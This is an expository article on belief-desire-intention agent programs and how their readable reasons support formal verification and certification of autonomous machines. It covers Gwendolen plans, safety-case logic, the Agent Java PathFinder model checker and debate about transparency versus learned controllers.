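# Rational agent programs and the certification of machine decisions

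## Background: rational agents, learned controllers and certification

A rational agent program is decision-making software that stores its beliefs (statements about the world), goals (conditions to bring about) and plans (rules for acting on them) as separate, readable data. Programmers use such programs to make the high-level decisions in robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft. Each decision follows from particular beliefs, goals and plans, so a person can look up the reason for it. A neural network keeps no such record, because it makes decisions by doing arithmetic on a large set of numbers fixed by training. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their co-authors work in formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics and logic to check systems against their requirements. They argue that being able to look up the reasons for decisions makes rational agents easier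 to certify. Certification is an independent body's decision that a machine complies with the regulations.

### Autonomy and the question "why"

The machines at issue are autonomous systems, which decide what to do and when without a human approving each choice. In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher distinguish them from automatic systems, which follow a script, and adaptive systems, which adjust continuously to their surroundings. In their example, a legged robot walking in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand is adaptive if it takes shorter steps on the ice, but autonomous only if it could also turn aside to examine an object of interest. They admit that the line is often hard to draw, and many real machines share control with a person. On PACT, a scale of autonomy common in aerospace, the boundary that matters here is between level 4a, where the system acts if the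 human approves, and level 4b, where it acts unless the human objects.

Engineers who assess ordinary software ask what it does and when. For software that makes its own choices, *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) adds the question of why it chose to do it. Suppose two driverless cars brake at the same instant on the same street, one because it detected a child near the kerb and the other because it mistook a shadow for a wall. A record of what happened and when would show no difference, but an assessor would still expect the two cars to behave very differently on the next street.

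When a human is in charge, assessors largely rely on assumptions about why that person makes particular decisions. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot with the right information and capabilities will act to keep the aircraft safe, and Fisher and colleagues note that the safety analysis rarely goes further. Once software replaces the pilot, this assumption no longer applies, so the assessor has to examine the software's choices directly.

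### From Bratman's theory of intention to agent languages

Most rational agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which began in philosophy. In Bratman's theory, intentions are elements of partial plans of action and play a role in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires cannot. For example, a person can want to spend the afternoon reading and also want to spend it in the garden. Once she intends to read, she treats the choice as settled for the time being and thinks about how to carry it out.

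Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, used this theory to sketch the design of a machine. They addressed the problem that deliberation takes time, during which the world changes. Plans an agent has already adopted reduce the deliberation it needs. An intention to read a certain book poses a definite problem (borrow it from the library or buy it?), and an intention to pay for it in cash rules out spending all one's cash at lunch. Plans can reduce deliberation only if they are fairly stable, but they must also be open to revision. The design therefore includes an override mechanism, a set of conditions under which a new option reopens an earlier decision.

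The step to working systems owes most to Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, took air traffic management as their example and asked what such a system must store:

- It needs beliefs because no single act of sensing reveals the whole situation; wind data, for instance, come only from some aircraft at some places and times.
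- It needs desires, a record of its objectives, which may conflict.
- It needs intentions because recomputing the best course at every change is too slow, while running a chosen course to the end regardless is too risky.

Their own system, OASIS, was then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data and ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once. The agent that set the landing order kept to its schedule until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer meet its assigned time. A change in the wind alone was not enough to reopen the schedule.

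Rao and Georgeff also had a logic of belief, desire and intention, but a program that reasoned by proving theorems in it might take unbounded time to act. So they simplified beliefs to plain facts about the current state of the world, plans to recipes written in advance, and intentions to stacks of partly executed plans. They kept all three as identifiable data structures, partly because this helps when a system must communicate with people and partly because they expected it to simplify verification.

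Later agent languages use the same arrangement. AgentSpeak, the ancestor of most of them, expresses BDI agents in a modified form of logic programming. Jason descends from AgentSpeak, and Gwendolen, the language in which Fisher, Dennis and their colleagues write the agents they verify, builds on Jason. Bratman and his co-authors used "plan" only for something an agent has adopted, but in these languages a plan is a rule in a library, available for use. An intention is a goal that the agent is pursuing through a plan it has selected. Using these terms does not imply a claim about minds. A belief is a symbolic statement that the program currently treats as true, and it may be false.

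### One plan, step by step

Fisher and colleagues illustrate agent programming with a plan for getting something to eat. In Gwendolen's notation it looks roughly like this:

```
+!eat : {B has_money, ~B has_food}
        ← +!go_to_shop; buy_food; +!go_home; eat; +eaten
```

The part before the colon is the triggering event, here the adoption of the goal "eat". The braces contain the guard, a condition on the agent's beliefs (and sometimes goals) that must be true for the plan to apply. The body follows the arrow and is a list of steps that Gwendolen programmers call deeds. This body has two subgoals, two actions that other parts of the system carry out, and a final update that records the belief "eaten".

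The second half of the guard, `~B has_food`, tests whether a belief is missing. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan explain in their survey, *BDI Agent Architectures*, that this is the only form of negation in many BDI languages, where a statement counts as false if the agent cannot find or derive it. The guard therefore passes both when a sensor has found the cupboard empty and when no sensor has checked it.

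An interpreter runs the program in a repeating cycle, which *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) divides into six stages. Suppose the agent has just adopted the goal "eat" and believes it has money, but has no belief about food.

1. The interpreter selects an intention to work on, in this case the one that contains the new goal.
2. It searches the plan library for plans whose trigger matches the event and whose guard holds. The plan above qualifies.
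3. It picks one of the qualifying plans, by default the first in the library, and puts the plan's body on the intention in place of the unplanned event.
4. It processes the top deed, which here means committing to the subgoal of going to the shop.
5. It takes in percepts, the items of information that sensors and other subsystems deliver, and revises the beliefs that depend on them.
6. It handles incoming messages, and the cycle starts again.

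Other BDI languages cut the cycle up differently, but de Silva and colleagues find that its basic steps have changed little in thirty years.

The reason for an action is visible in the intention itself. Gwendolen stores an intention as a stack of rows, and each row pairs a deed with the event that put it there. (A further column holds the values of variables, which this plan does not have.) After stage 3 the top of the stack looks like this:

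| Event | Deed |
|---|---|
| `+!eat` | `+!go_to_shop` |
| `+!eat` | `buy_food` |
| `+!eat` | `+!go_home` |
| `+!eat` | `eat` |
| `+!eat` | `+eaten` |

The entry to the left of `buy_food` shows why the agent is about to buy food. When the agent adopts a plan for the subgoal of going to the shop, it puts the plan's steps on top of the stack, with `+!go_to_shop` beside them. An engineer can then read down the stack to see that the agent is walking along the street to reach the shop, and going to the shop to get a meal.

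The row shows what the action is for, but not the circumstances that made this plan suitable. The interpreter checks the guard at stage 2 and then passes on only the event, the body and the values of variables. After that, "because it had money and no food" can be recovered only from the program text and the agent's beliefs at that moment. Those beliefs soon change, so an investigator who arrives after an accident would need a log of them. Gwendolen does label each belief with its source, either perception or the agent's own reasoning, which helps trace a mistaken belief back to a sensor.

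The default rule at stage 3 leaves another gap. If the library also contains a plan for ordering a delivery lower in the list, and its guard holds too, the agent still goes to the shop. It prefers the shop because of the order in which a programmer listed the plans, not because of any belief or goal. Programmers can replace the default with their own selection rule, which then becomes part of the reason.

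The reasons an agent failed to act can also be found. If the agent lacks the belief "has money" and no other plan fits, Gwendolen raises a special event to mark the goal as a problem. Another plan may respond to that event, for example by suspending the intention until the beliefs change. If a new belief matches no plan, however, the interpreter ignores it. Dennis defends this on the ground that most changes of belief need no response, but it also means that the interpreter gives no warning when a programmer has forgotten to write a plan for a belief that does need one.

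### The layers beneath the agent

In an autonomous machine, other software handles the details of an action such as `buy_food`, like how to move a hand or count coins. Fisher and colleagues describe this arrangement as three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware that interacts with the world, including sensors, motors and propulsion. Above it, the control system handles continuous quantities such as speed and heading, using feedback equations or sometimes neural networks. The agent sits on top and makes discrete choices, meaning choices among a limited number of distinct options. In an unmanned aircraft, the agent picks a destination and the autopilot flies there. The agent steps in again only when a new destination is needed, or when a fault or something unexpected occurs.

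The two upper layers need a translator because the control system produces measurements, while the agent reasons with statements. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a satellite whose control system reports a thruster fuel pressure of 65.3, when the agent needs something like "a thruster is broken". The satellite software has a separate component, the abstraction engine, that turns the numbers into beliefs and the agent's decisions into instructions for the controllers. Somebody has to choose the thresholds for these beliefs, and if the engine declares a thruster broken at the wrong pressure, the agent will start from a false belief even if its reasoning is correct.

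Engineers traditionally wrote the decisions and the continuous control as one large model. Dennis and colleagues object that such a model makes the decision-making hard to understand, reuse and check by itself, and that it is difficult to extract a high-level account of why the system took a decision. When the two are separated, however, analysing the agent alone can establish only what it decides, not the effects of those decisions in the world.

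### Learned controllers

A learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the common training methods. In supervised learning, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those in a set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, and the procedure adjusts it to collect more reward. Training a neural network produces a set of numerical parameters called weights.

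A network could also make the choice about food. It might take one number for the money in hand and another for the food in the cupboard, combine them with its weights through several layers of arithmetic, and produce a score each for shopping, eating and waiting. The machine then does whatever scored highest. Given money and an empty cupboard, the network may well send the machine to the shop, as the agent program did. An engineer can print every number involved, but no weight is labelled "has money" and no row links the trip to a goal. Even the reward used to train the weights need not appear in the finished network. The engineer has to infer the reason for the trip, for instance by changing the inputs and watching how the scores move.

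Hand-written systems can have this problem too. Fisher and colleagues list complex control systems, many of them written by hand, alongside neural networks as systems whose reasons for acting are often opaque. Designers can also build mixed systems, in which learned components and a symbolic agent or planner share the work of perceiving and deciding. Agiollo and Omicini report that researchers propose dozens of new frameworks for such systems every year. Some rely on large language models and keep the agent's picture of the world as ordinary text, which Agiollo and Omicini treat as a set of beliefs. A person can read this text, but a neural network, not a written plan, determines what the agent does with it.

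### Certification, assurance and the safety case

In certification, an independent body determines that a system complies with the applicable regulations. Fisher and colleagues describe the process as a negotiation in which an applicant tries to convince a legal authority that it has explored the relevant safety requirements and dealt with them appropriately. To do this, the applicant needs to create assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system meets its requirements. A manufacturer can have good assurance for a machine that no authority has certified, and some machines may be impossible to certify only because no regulation yet allows for them.

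In many industries the applicant sets out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The evidence usually includes the safety requirements, an analysis of hazards (ways the system could cause harm), a description of the design, and the results of reviews, tests, simulations and mathematical analyses. A good safety case also states its assumptions so that the authority can challenge them. Some of the evidence concerns verification, which Dennis and Fisher define as checking a product against its specification. The rest concerns validation, which means checking whether the product meets the real need. A machine can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification is wrong.

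To support the claim that an unmanned aircraft will avoid an oncoming aircraft, the applicant has to show that the sensors detect the other aircraft in time, that the detection reaches the agent as a belief, that an agent with this belief selects a plan to turn away, that the autopilot carries out the turn, and that the turn is sharp enough. Flight trials provide evidence about the sensors, and control theory and simulation provide evidence about the turn. The readable agent program provides direct evidence only about the step from belief to plan. In a crewed aircraft, the assessor would have assumed that a competent pilot handled this step.

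## The argument from readable reasons to certification

A proof that an unmanned aircraft's agent turns away whenever it believes another aircraft is approaching covers only one step of the safety case. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that this step deserves an analysis of its own, and that a rational agent makes the analysis feasible. They do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

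1. An autonomous system makes choices that a pilot, driver or operator would otherwise make, so its safety case has to cover those choices.
2. Engineers can build the system in layers, so that one component makes all the high-level choices.
3. If that component is a rational agent, its beliefs, goals and intentions are explicit, and an analyst can examine why it makes a choice as well as which choice it makes.
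4. The agent chooses among a limited number of distinct options, so a computer can explore every choice it might make.
5. Analysts can therefore prove that the agent never chooses an option that it believes will lead to a bad situation.
6. Nobody can prove that a bad situation will never occur, because nobody has a complete model of the world, and certifiers do not expect such a proof for a human pilot either.

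They conclude that a proof about the agent's choices is useful evidence for certification, and that the safety case for a crewed machine has only an assumption about the human in its place.

Neural networks lack the explicit reasons that the argument requires. The argument concludes only that agents are easier to certify than learned controllers, not that learned controllers are impossible to certify. Engineers can test a neural network and sometimes prove facts about its outputs. But the network has no stored beliefs for a proof to refer to, so it is unclear what it would mean to prove that it never chose something it believed to be dangerous.

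The claim that a computer can explore every choice depends on keeping the agent's decisions simple. Fisher and colleagues point out that an agent rarely uses the exact value from a sensor, only whether it has reached a threshold. Some restriction of this kind is necessary. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves that, for programs with unlimited memory and running time, no algorithm can always finish and correctly determine whether a program will keep its original goal. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever stop. A program could simulate another program and change its goal only if the simulated one stops. The theorem does not cover restricted classes of program, such as the one used by Dennis and colleagues, who assume that any run of the agent passes through a finite number of different states.

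Robot designers still use the argument. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) justifies choosing a BDI agent partly on the ground that engineers can verify its decisions. This verification happens before the robot operates, so it does not slow the robot down.

### From what happens to what the agent believes

The argument replaces a requirement about the world with a requirement about the agent. The formulas that express the change use these symbols:

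| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬ | not |
| □ | at all future moments |
| ◇ | at some future moment |
| ⇒ | if … then |
| B | the agent believes that |
| I | the agent intends |
| φ | a goal the agent might pursue |
| bad | a situation the designers want to avoid |

Engineers traditionally try to establish □¬bad, which means nothing bad ever happens. For an aircraft, "bad" might mean "on a collision course". To prove □¬bad, an analyst would have to model the wind, the engines, the sensors and the behaviour of other pilots. Dennis and colleagues propose checking □B¬bad instead, which means that at every moment the agent believes nothing bad is happening. They treat requirements to achieve something in the same way, so ◇good (something good eventually happens) becomes ◇B good (the agent eventually believes it has happened).

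They also mention B□¬bad as an alternative for agents that can hold beliefs about the future. Moving the B to the front changes the meaning. For example, an aircraft's agent may believe that it is not on a collision course now but have no belief about the next minute.

None of these formulas mentions a choice. Fisher and colleagues make the connection with this rule:

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. For example, an agent that believes a descent to 1,000 feet will end in a collision must never intend that descent.

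Engineers cannot enter the rule into the checking software as written, because in the property language that Dennis and colleagues define, B can apply only to a simple fact, and "φ ⇒ ◇bad" is a conditional statement about the future. An engineer would have to give the program a simple belief such as "descent unsafe" and then check that the agent never intends to descend while it holds that belief. So the rule is a pattern for writing many specific properties, and somebody has to think of each one. If nobody programs the agent to form beliefs about the consequences of descending, it satisfies the general rule without any foresight.

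The rule also gives the wrong answer in some emergencies. Suppose both engines fail over a city and the agent believes that somebody will be hurt whatever it does. In this logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its second half is true, and an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The agent therefore believes "φ ⇒ ◇bad" for every φ, and the rule forbids all of its options, including a glide towards the emptiest field. A good pilot would take the least bad option. Fisher and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the future work they put first would address it by verifying that the agent never chooses an option it believes is more likely to turn out badly than the others, and by taking into account how serious each bad outcome would be.

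### Two reasons for judging the agent by its beliefs

Fisher and colleagues give a practical reason for the change. Engineers can build increasingly precise models of the world, but none will be perfect, so nobody can be certain what effect an action will have. Dennis and colleagues add that a detailed model contains assumptions, often buried so deep in its code that neither its users nor its programmers know about them. In their method, the checker instead gives the agent every possible combination of percepts. Anyone who wants a stronger result must write an extra assumption about the world as a separate formula, which a certifier can read and dispute.

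In slides also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher connects this with the way authorities assess risk. Current approaches often assume that a system has a finite set of hazards, which engineers can identify beforehand and which will not change during the system's life. Engineers can list the decisions that will arise and write the answers in advance only if the environment is predictable, so for uncertain environments Fisher wants to verify how and why the system decides.

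Fisher and colleagues argue that a proof about the agent's decisions does not first require a model of everything else. An incomplete model is still better than none, and they do not suggest that engineers assess the lower layers without one.

Their other reason is that we judge people in a similar way. We regard a person's behaviour as safe, they write, if the person has considered all the available information and competently made what they believe is the safest possible decision. Someone who does this and still has an accident has usually done nothing wrong. Dennis and colleagues observe that the agent often replaces a pilot or operator, so an assessor wants to know, among other things, whether it would make the same decisions as that person given the same sensor information. The agent is easier to assess in one respect, because analysts can inspect its intentions but must assume that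 the pilot's are good.

However, the human standard is stricter than the rule about beliefs and intentions, because it also requires pilots to look for danger. A pilot who never looks out of the window may have no belief about oncoming traffic, and so follow the rule by never knowingly flying towards any, but would not be competent. Analysts could add a similar requirement for an agent, for example by checking that it always requests a traffic scan before it turns.

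### Deliberate and accidental danger

A proof that the agent follows the rule helps separate danger it causes deliberately from danger it causes by accident. Fisher and colleagues ask whether the same danger is worse when a robot causes it deliberately. They think the difference can matter, particularly to the public, and remark that few safeguards would protect us from a "vindictive" robot. An analyst can examine the agent to tell whether it knew about the danger and went ahead, or whether its beliefs were not accurate enough. Fisher and colleagues call the agent "innocent" in the second case. If the proof rules out the deliberate case, any accident must come from false or missing beliefs, or from a failure elsewhere in the machine.

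"Deliberate" has a broad meaning here, because Fisher's rule applies to every bad consequence the agent foresees. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which formally defines intention, also makes intention depend on what the agent believes. It separates direct intent, where the agent desires the outcome, from indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what the agent desires. For example, a delivery robot might believe that its quickest route will take it into a crowd and injure someone. The robot has no direct intent to injure, since that isn't part of its goal, but Fisher's rule still forbids the route because the robot foresees the injury.

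*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) supports the claim that these judgements are easier for rational agents. It describes establishing whether an agent acted with a given intention as straightforward for BDI agents and much harder for agents based on machine learning. But it also adds negligence as a category between intentional and accidental harm. Under the division used by Fisher and colleagues, a robot whose designers left out an obvious sensor is as innocent as one that met something nobody could have predicted, although a certifier would want to treat the two very differently.

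Fisher and colleagues would look for that difference in another part of the safety case. They divide the assurance of an autonomous system into two analyses, one of whether it makes only correct choices given its beliefs and one of how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. Their article covers only the first.

Dennis and colleagues show how to put the two together in a simplified example, in which a robot searches a grid of nine squares for an earthquake survivor. Using the model checker, they established a fact about the robot's reasoning: if it never believes that it sees a human, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. Then they wrote down three assumptions about the world:

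- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square.
- The robot believes it has reached a square exactly when it is really there.
- The survivor does not move.

An automatic prover derived from these assumptions that the robot will find the survivor. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the robot and the survivor might keep missing each other. A certifier who accepts the proof knows what tests of the sensors and motors still have to establish. But "exactly when" allows no errors, and real sensors have error rates.

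### Danger that the agent never notices

An agent that cannot detect danger will never believe that it is in danger. Whether such an agent passes the safety check depends on where the "not" stands in the formula. □B¬bad requires the agent to believe, at every moment, that the situation is not bad. □¬B bad only requires that it never believes the situation is bad. For an agent whose beliefs do not contradict each other, the possibilities at any one moment are:

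| The agent's belief | ¬B bad | B¬bad |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is bad | false | false |
| The situation is not bad | true | true |
| No belief either way | true | false |

The two formulas differ only in the last row, which describes a blind agent. Such an agent satisfies □¬B bad but not □B¬bad. Dennis and colleagues write □B¬bad but explain it as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is what □¬B bad means. An engineer who worked from the explanation would check □¬B bad, the weaker property.

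The property language makes this mistake easy to make. B can apply only to a simple fact, so an engineer can write ¬B bad directly. To express B¬bad, the engineer must add a separate fact, such as "clear", and code that decides when to record it. If the program records "clear" whenever it has no evidence of danger, the stronger formula gives no more protection than the weaker one.

When the rescue robot stands in a square and has no belief that a human is there, one of its plans adds the belief that the square is empty. Once it holds this belief for every square, another rule lets it conclude that the area is empty, and it may leave. That rule, like the guard on the eating plan, treats a missing belief as false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. Dennis and colleagues verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that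 the area is empty. This property holds even if a survivor lies under rubble that the sensors cannot penetrate, because the robot takes a square to be empty when it has detected nobody there.

Fisher and colleagues anticipate this case. They say that the robot could be wrong, but that this does not make the autonomous system incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. The assumption about perfect sensors is a further reply, since it makes the risk visible to a certifier. These replies justify analysing the sensors separately, but they do not justify the belief "empty". A programmer could have recorded "searched, nothing detected" and written a separate plan for deciding how many searches are enough. The robot would then have had better information, and the decision to give up on a square would have been visible in the program.

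The same weakness affects requirements to achieve something. The plan for getting a meal ends by recording the belief "eaten", whether or not any sensor has confirmed it, so the agent may believe it has eaten after a failed attempt. Fisher and colleagues describe a second robot, which lifts rubble off survivors and could be programmed either way. It could conclude that a survivor is free simply because it has moved some rubble, or it could keep lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. With the more careful program, they can prove that the robot will eventually believe the survivor is free only if they assume that its sensors will at some point report a clear area. The more careful program therefore has the weaker theorem, and a certifier who compared only the theorems would choose the less careful one.

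A good agent should notice when things go wrong, so it should not be required always to believe that all is well. Fisher and colleagues therefore prove that a satellite forms an intention to return to its path once it believes it has left, rather than that it always believes it is on the path. Another useful kind of property requires a positive belief before a risky action. For example, an aircraft that believes it is taxiing must also believe it has clearance, so it has to stay where it is if it has heard nothing from the control tower.

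### Misleading names and bad rules

Even a positive belief called "safe" may have little to do with safety. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics", names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers give to parts of their AI programs. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) takes up the complaint again. A longer extract from McDermott in *wishful mnemonics* (2023) includes his remedy, which is to rename the loop G0034 and see whether anyone is still convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

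If an engineer replaces "can leave", "found" and "area empty" with G0034, G0035 and G0036 throughout the rescue robot's program and the property, the proof remains valid, because the checker never used the English meanings. It now shows that whenever the agent holds G0034, it also holds G0035 or G0036. The connection between G0036 and an empty area comes from the sensors, the abstraction engine and the plan that marks squares as empty. Similarly, suppose a car's abstraction engine records "safe" whenever the nearest detected object is more than five metres away. This rule may be reasonable in a car park and useless on a motorway, but every theorem about "safe" remains true in both places.

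Fisher and several co-authors address part of this worry in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020). One could ascribe to a thermostat the goal of keeping a room at a fixed temperature, so they recommend treating a system as a rational agent only when describing it in terms of goals and beliefs has some benefit. This is sensible advice about the words "belief" and "goal", but it does not help with the names of particular beliefs. The assumptions about the rescue robot help more with those names. Dennis and colleagues state that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two share a square, which specifies what the name is supposed to mean and lets an engineer test it. "Safe" would need a definition in terms of distances and speeds before anyone could test it.

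Clear names make it easier for people to find bad rules. A car might have a plan to brake if it believes a pedestrian is on a crossing, but no plan for pedestrians anywhere else. The model checker may confirm that the car always follows the plan, but the car will still hit someone who steps out between parked vehicles. An experienced reviewer could spot the omission by reading the plan, which would be far harder with a table of weights, but someone still has to think of the missing case. In Dennis and Fisher's terms, a proof verifies the program but does not validate it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating the verified formulas into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can check them against what they need. This would help people notice the missing pedestrian case, but it would not clarify what "safe" means,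 because the translation would contain the same word.

### The argument in AI safety debate

MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) brought similar arguments to people concerned with much more general AI. Its author, Luke Muehlhauser, was then director of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of highly capable AI. He described what he took to be a common view, that testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, but that a system people can inspect allows further kinds of checking. On this view, logic-based systems are typically easier to inspect than statistical ones, although statistical methods are often more capable. If this view is right, he suggested, people who want future AI to be reliable should invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in making opaque methods more transparent.

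A commenter on Muehlhauser's forum post about *Transparency in safety-critical systems* used quicksort, a common procedure for sorting lists, to illustrate the advantage of inspection. Someone who tests quicksort on a thousand large random lists will probably find that it is always fast. But rare inputs make it extremely slow, and an attacker who can read the code can construct one. A critic of transparency had argued that reviewers do worse once they see the source code, because the names of variables and functions suggest what each part is for and the reviewers then test it less. The commenter replied that a mechanical proof does not depend on how a reader understands the code. That is correct, so a misleading name in the program does not affect the proof. But a person still has to read the property being proved, and may misunderstand the word "safe" in it.

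Muehlhauser also gave the case against relying on logic. He quoted John Fox, who wrote in 1993 that formal methods are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards that will arise in use. Nobody can exhaustively monitor the surroundings in which real systems operate, and correctly designed software can still fail because of corrupted data or a faulty connection to another system. Formal methods are also expensive. Muehlhauser quoted Jonathan Bowen and Michael Hinchey, who reported that developers applied them to only about a tenth of CICS, a project often cited as a major success for the approach.

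He ended with some doubts about the common view. Two hundred logical rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a set of variables linked by probabilities) with two hundred nodes, but it is less obvious that this holds with 100,000 of each. One can at least query the network about what it "believes" about X. A commenter objected that this works only if some node corresponds to what we mean by X and we know which one. Another answered that such networks can also handle queries that match no single node. Muehlhauser also wondered whether "logic-based" is the right category, and how much of a system's transparency comes from the interface people use to inspect it. His description of neural networks as black boxes dates from 2013, and researchers have since developed many more ways of examining them.

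In MIRI's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014), Muehlhauser asked Fisher about scale. Fisher answered that high-level rules remain relatively transparent as their number grows, but that proof methods do not scale so well. Verifying a very large agent is probably infeasible, so the aim is to keep the agent as small as possible. He hoped that where a network needs 100,000 nodes, an agent written in a symbolic language would need only 1,000 rules, or even 100.

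This answer separates readability from verifiability, which the argument for rational agents tends to treat as one advantage. A large agent program might remain readable after it has become too big to verify. Keeping the agent small also means moving work elsewhere. Fisher explained that in his group's approach, separate lower-level modules do the planning and the agent chooses among their plans. A proof about the agent then establishes that it chooses correctly from the options it receives. If a planner never produces the safe route, the agent cannot choose it, and the proof does not reveal the omission.

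Muehlhauser also asked whether a logical agent would eventually have to be replaced by something more flexible and probabilistic. Fisher thought not, but acknowledged that realistic requirements soon involve probability and time. His example was a robot that, with a probability of at least 80%, replies within 30 seconds of a request. A verifier concerned with reasons would also want to include the robot's belief that someone has made the request and its intention to reply. In 2014 his group could verify either an agent's beliefs and intentions or probabilities, but was still developing ways to verify them together. Checking an agent against the improved safety rule, which compares how likely each option is to end badly, requires verifying both together.

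## Checking every execution of an agent program

The argument for rational agents depends on a computer being able to explore every choice an agent might make. Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues use program model checking, in which a tool runs the agent program in every possible way and compares each execution with a property, a requirement written as a logical formula. Ordinary model checking explores a simplified description of the program, which somebody has to write and which may differ from the code that runs on the machine. Program model checking removes this risk by exploring the code itself, but it takes much longer.

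In a later paper with the same title as the 2013 article, *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives a small example. A robot's agent has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is a path. The property to check is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The sensors can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so the tool explores four executions. When the sensors report both, the agent chooses the plan with the higher priority. If the programmer gave priority to following the path, the robot continues towards the obstacle instead of trying to stop. Dennis writes that the method typically finds errors of this kind, which occur because several things happen at once.

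### How the tool finds a violation

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes the tool, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), in detail. The agent program runs in an interpreter built from a library of Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions. The interpreter runs on Java PathFinder (JPF), a special version of the Java virtual machine, the software that executes Java programs. An ordinary virtual machine follows one execution to its end, but JPF saves the program's state wherever the program could continue in more than one way, follows one continuation, then returns to try the others.

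For the obstacle robot, a check goes roughly like this:

1. AJPF lists the simple facts that the property mentions, here whether the agent believes there is an obstacle and whether it has acted to stop.
2. It builds an automaton from the negation of the property. The automaton is a diagram of nodes and arrows that accepts only executions in which the property fails.
3. JPF starts the agent. When the interpreter asks for percepts, the environment model picks one of the four combinations at random. This model is a Java program that stands in for the sensors and the world beyond them. JPF treats the random pick as a branching point and explores all four options.
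4. As the agent reasons, AJPF looks up the listed facts in the agent's data and records which are true.
5. AJPF moves through the automaton in step with the agent, taking only the arrows that fit the recorded facts.
6. If the automaton accepts the execution, AJPF reports that execution as a counterexample. Otherwise JPF returns to a branching point with an untried option. When no options remain, the property holds for every execution that the environment model allows.

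Here the counterexample would show the sensors reporting an obstacle and a path, and the agent believing both and then choosing to follow the path. An engineer can read the counterexample to find the fault.

Some agents run for ever, so AJPF uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless execution if the execution passes through certain marked nodes infinitely often. The tool can detect this in finite time if the agent has only finitely many states, because an endless execution must then return to a state it has already visited. To refute "the agent eventually believes it has reached its destination", for example, AJPF looks for a path leading into a loop where the agent never acquires that belief, either on the path or in the loop. AJPF builds the combination of program and automaton progressively, as *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains, so it does not have to work out all of the program's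 behaviour first.

JPF also has to recognise a state when the agent returns to it. Two belief sets with the same members in a different order would look like different states, so the interpreter has to store every set in a standard form. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, describes another way to save time. JPF is a Java program that runs on an ordinary virtual machine. The agent runs on JPF's own virtual machine, which is slow, but the search for violations runs directly on the ordinary one, which is fast. That search uses a much smaller graph, in which each state is only a number and a list of which facts are true or false.

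The designer of the interpreter decides when AJPF updates these facts, usually after each rule the interpreter applies or after each complete reasoning cycle. If AJPF updates them only at the end of a cycle, a proof will not cover a belief that the agent adds and removes within the cycle.

### The property language

AJPF accepts properties with this syntax, where `a` is the name of an agent and `f` is a simple fact without variables:

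```
φ ::= B_a f | G_a f | I_a f | A_a f | P(f)
    | φ ∨ φ | ¬φ | φ U φ | φ R φ
```

The symbol ∨ means "or". Dennis and colleagues define the other operators as follows:

| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B_a f | f follows from the beliefs of agent a, by the inference rules of its programming language |
| G_a f | f is one of a's goals |
| I_a f | f is one of a's goals, and a has selected a plan that can achieve it |
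| A_a f | the last action that changed the environment was f, and a performed it |
| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment |
| φ U ψ | ψ becomes true at some moment, and φ is true at every moment before it |
| φ R ψ | φ is always true, or stays true up to and including a moment when ψ is true as well |

(Many textbooks write the two arguments of R in the opposite order.) The familiar operators follow from these. ◇φ means "true U φ", and □φ means that ¬φ never happens.

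The difference between G and I matters when an agent is stuck. An agent that wants to eat but has no money, and therefore no suitable plan, has the goal of eating but not the intention. Dennis and colleagues use I in a property of the robot that lifts rubble off survivors:

B human(x,y) ⇒ ◇(I free(human) ∨ B free(human))

If the robot believes there is a human at position (x,y), it will eventually either intend to free the human or believe the human is free. This property requires the robot to take up the task, but not to succeed at it.

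The action operator needs some care, because the formula A stop remains true until another action changes the environment. The percept operator can help an engineer find out whether information gets lost on its way to the agent, for instance by checking that P(obstacle) always leads to B obstacle. But "environment" here means the Java program that supplies the percepts, so even P describes a simulation and not the real world.

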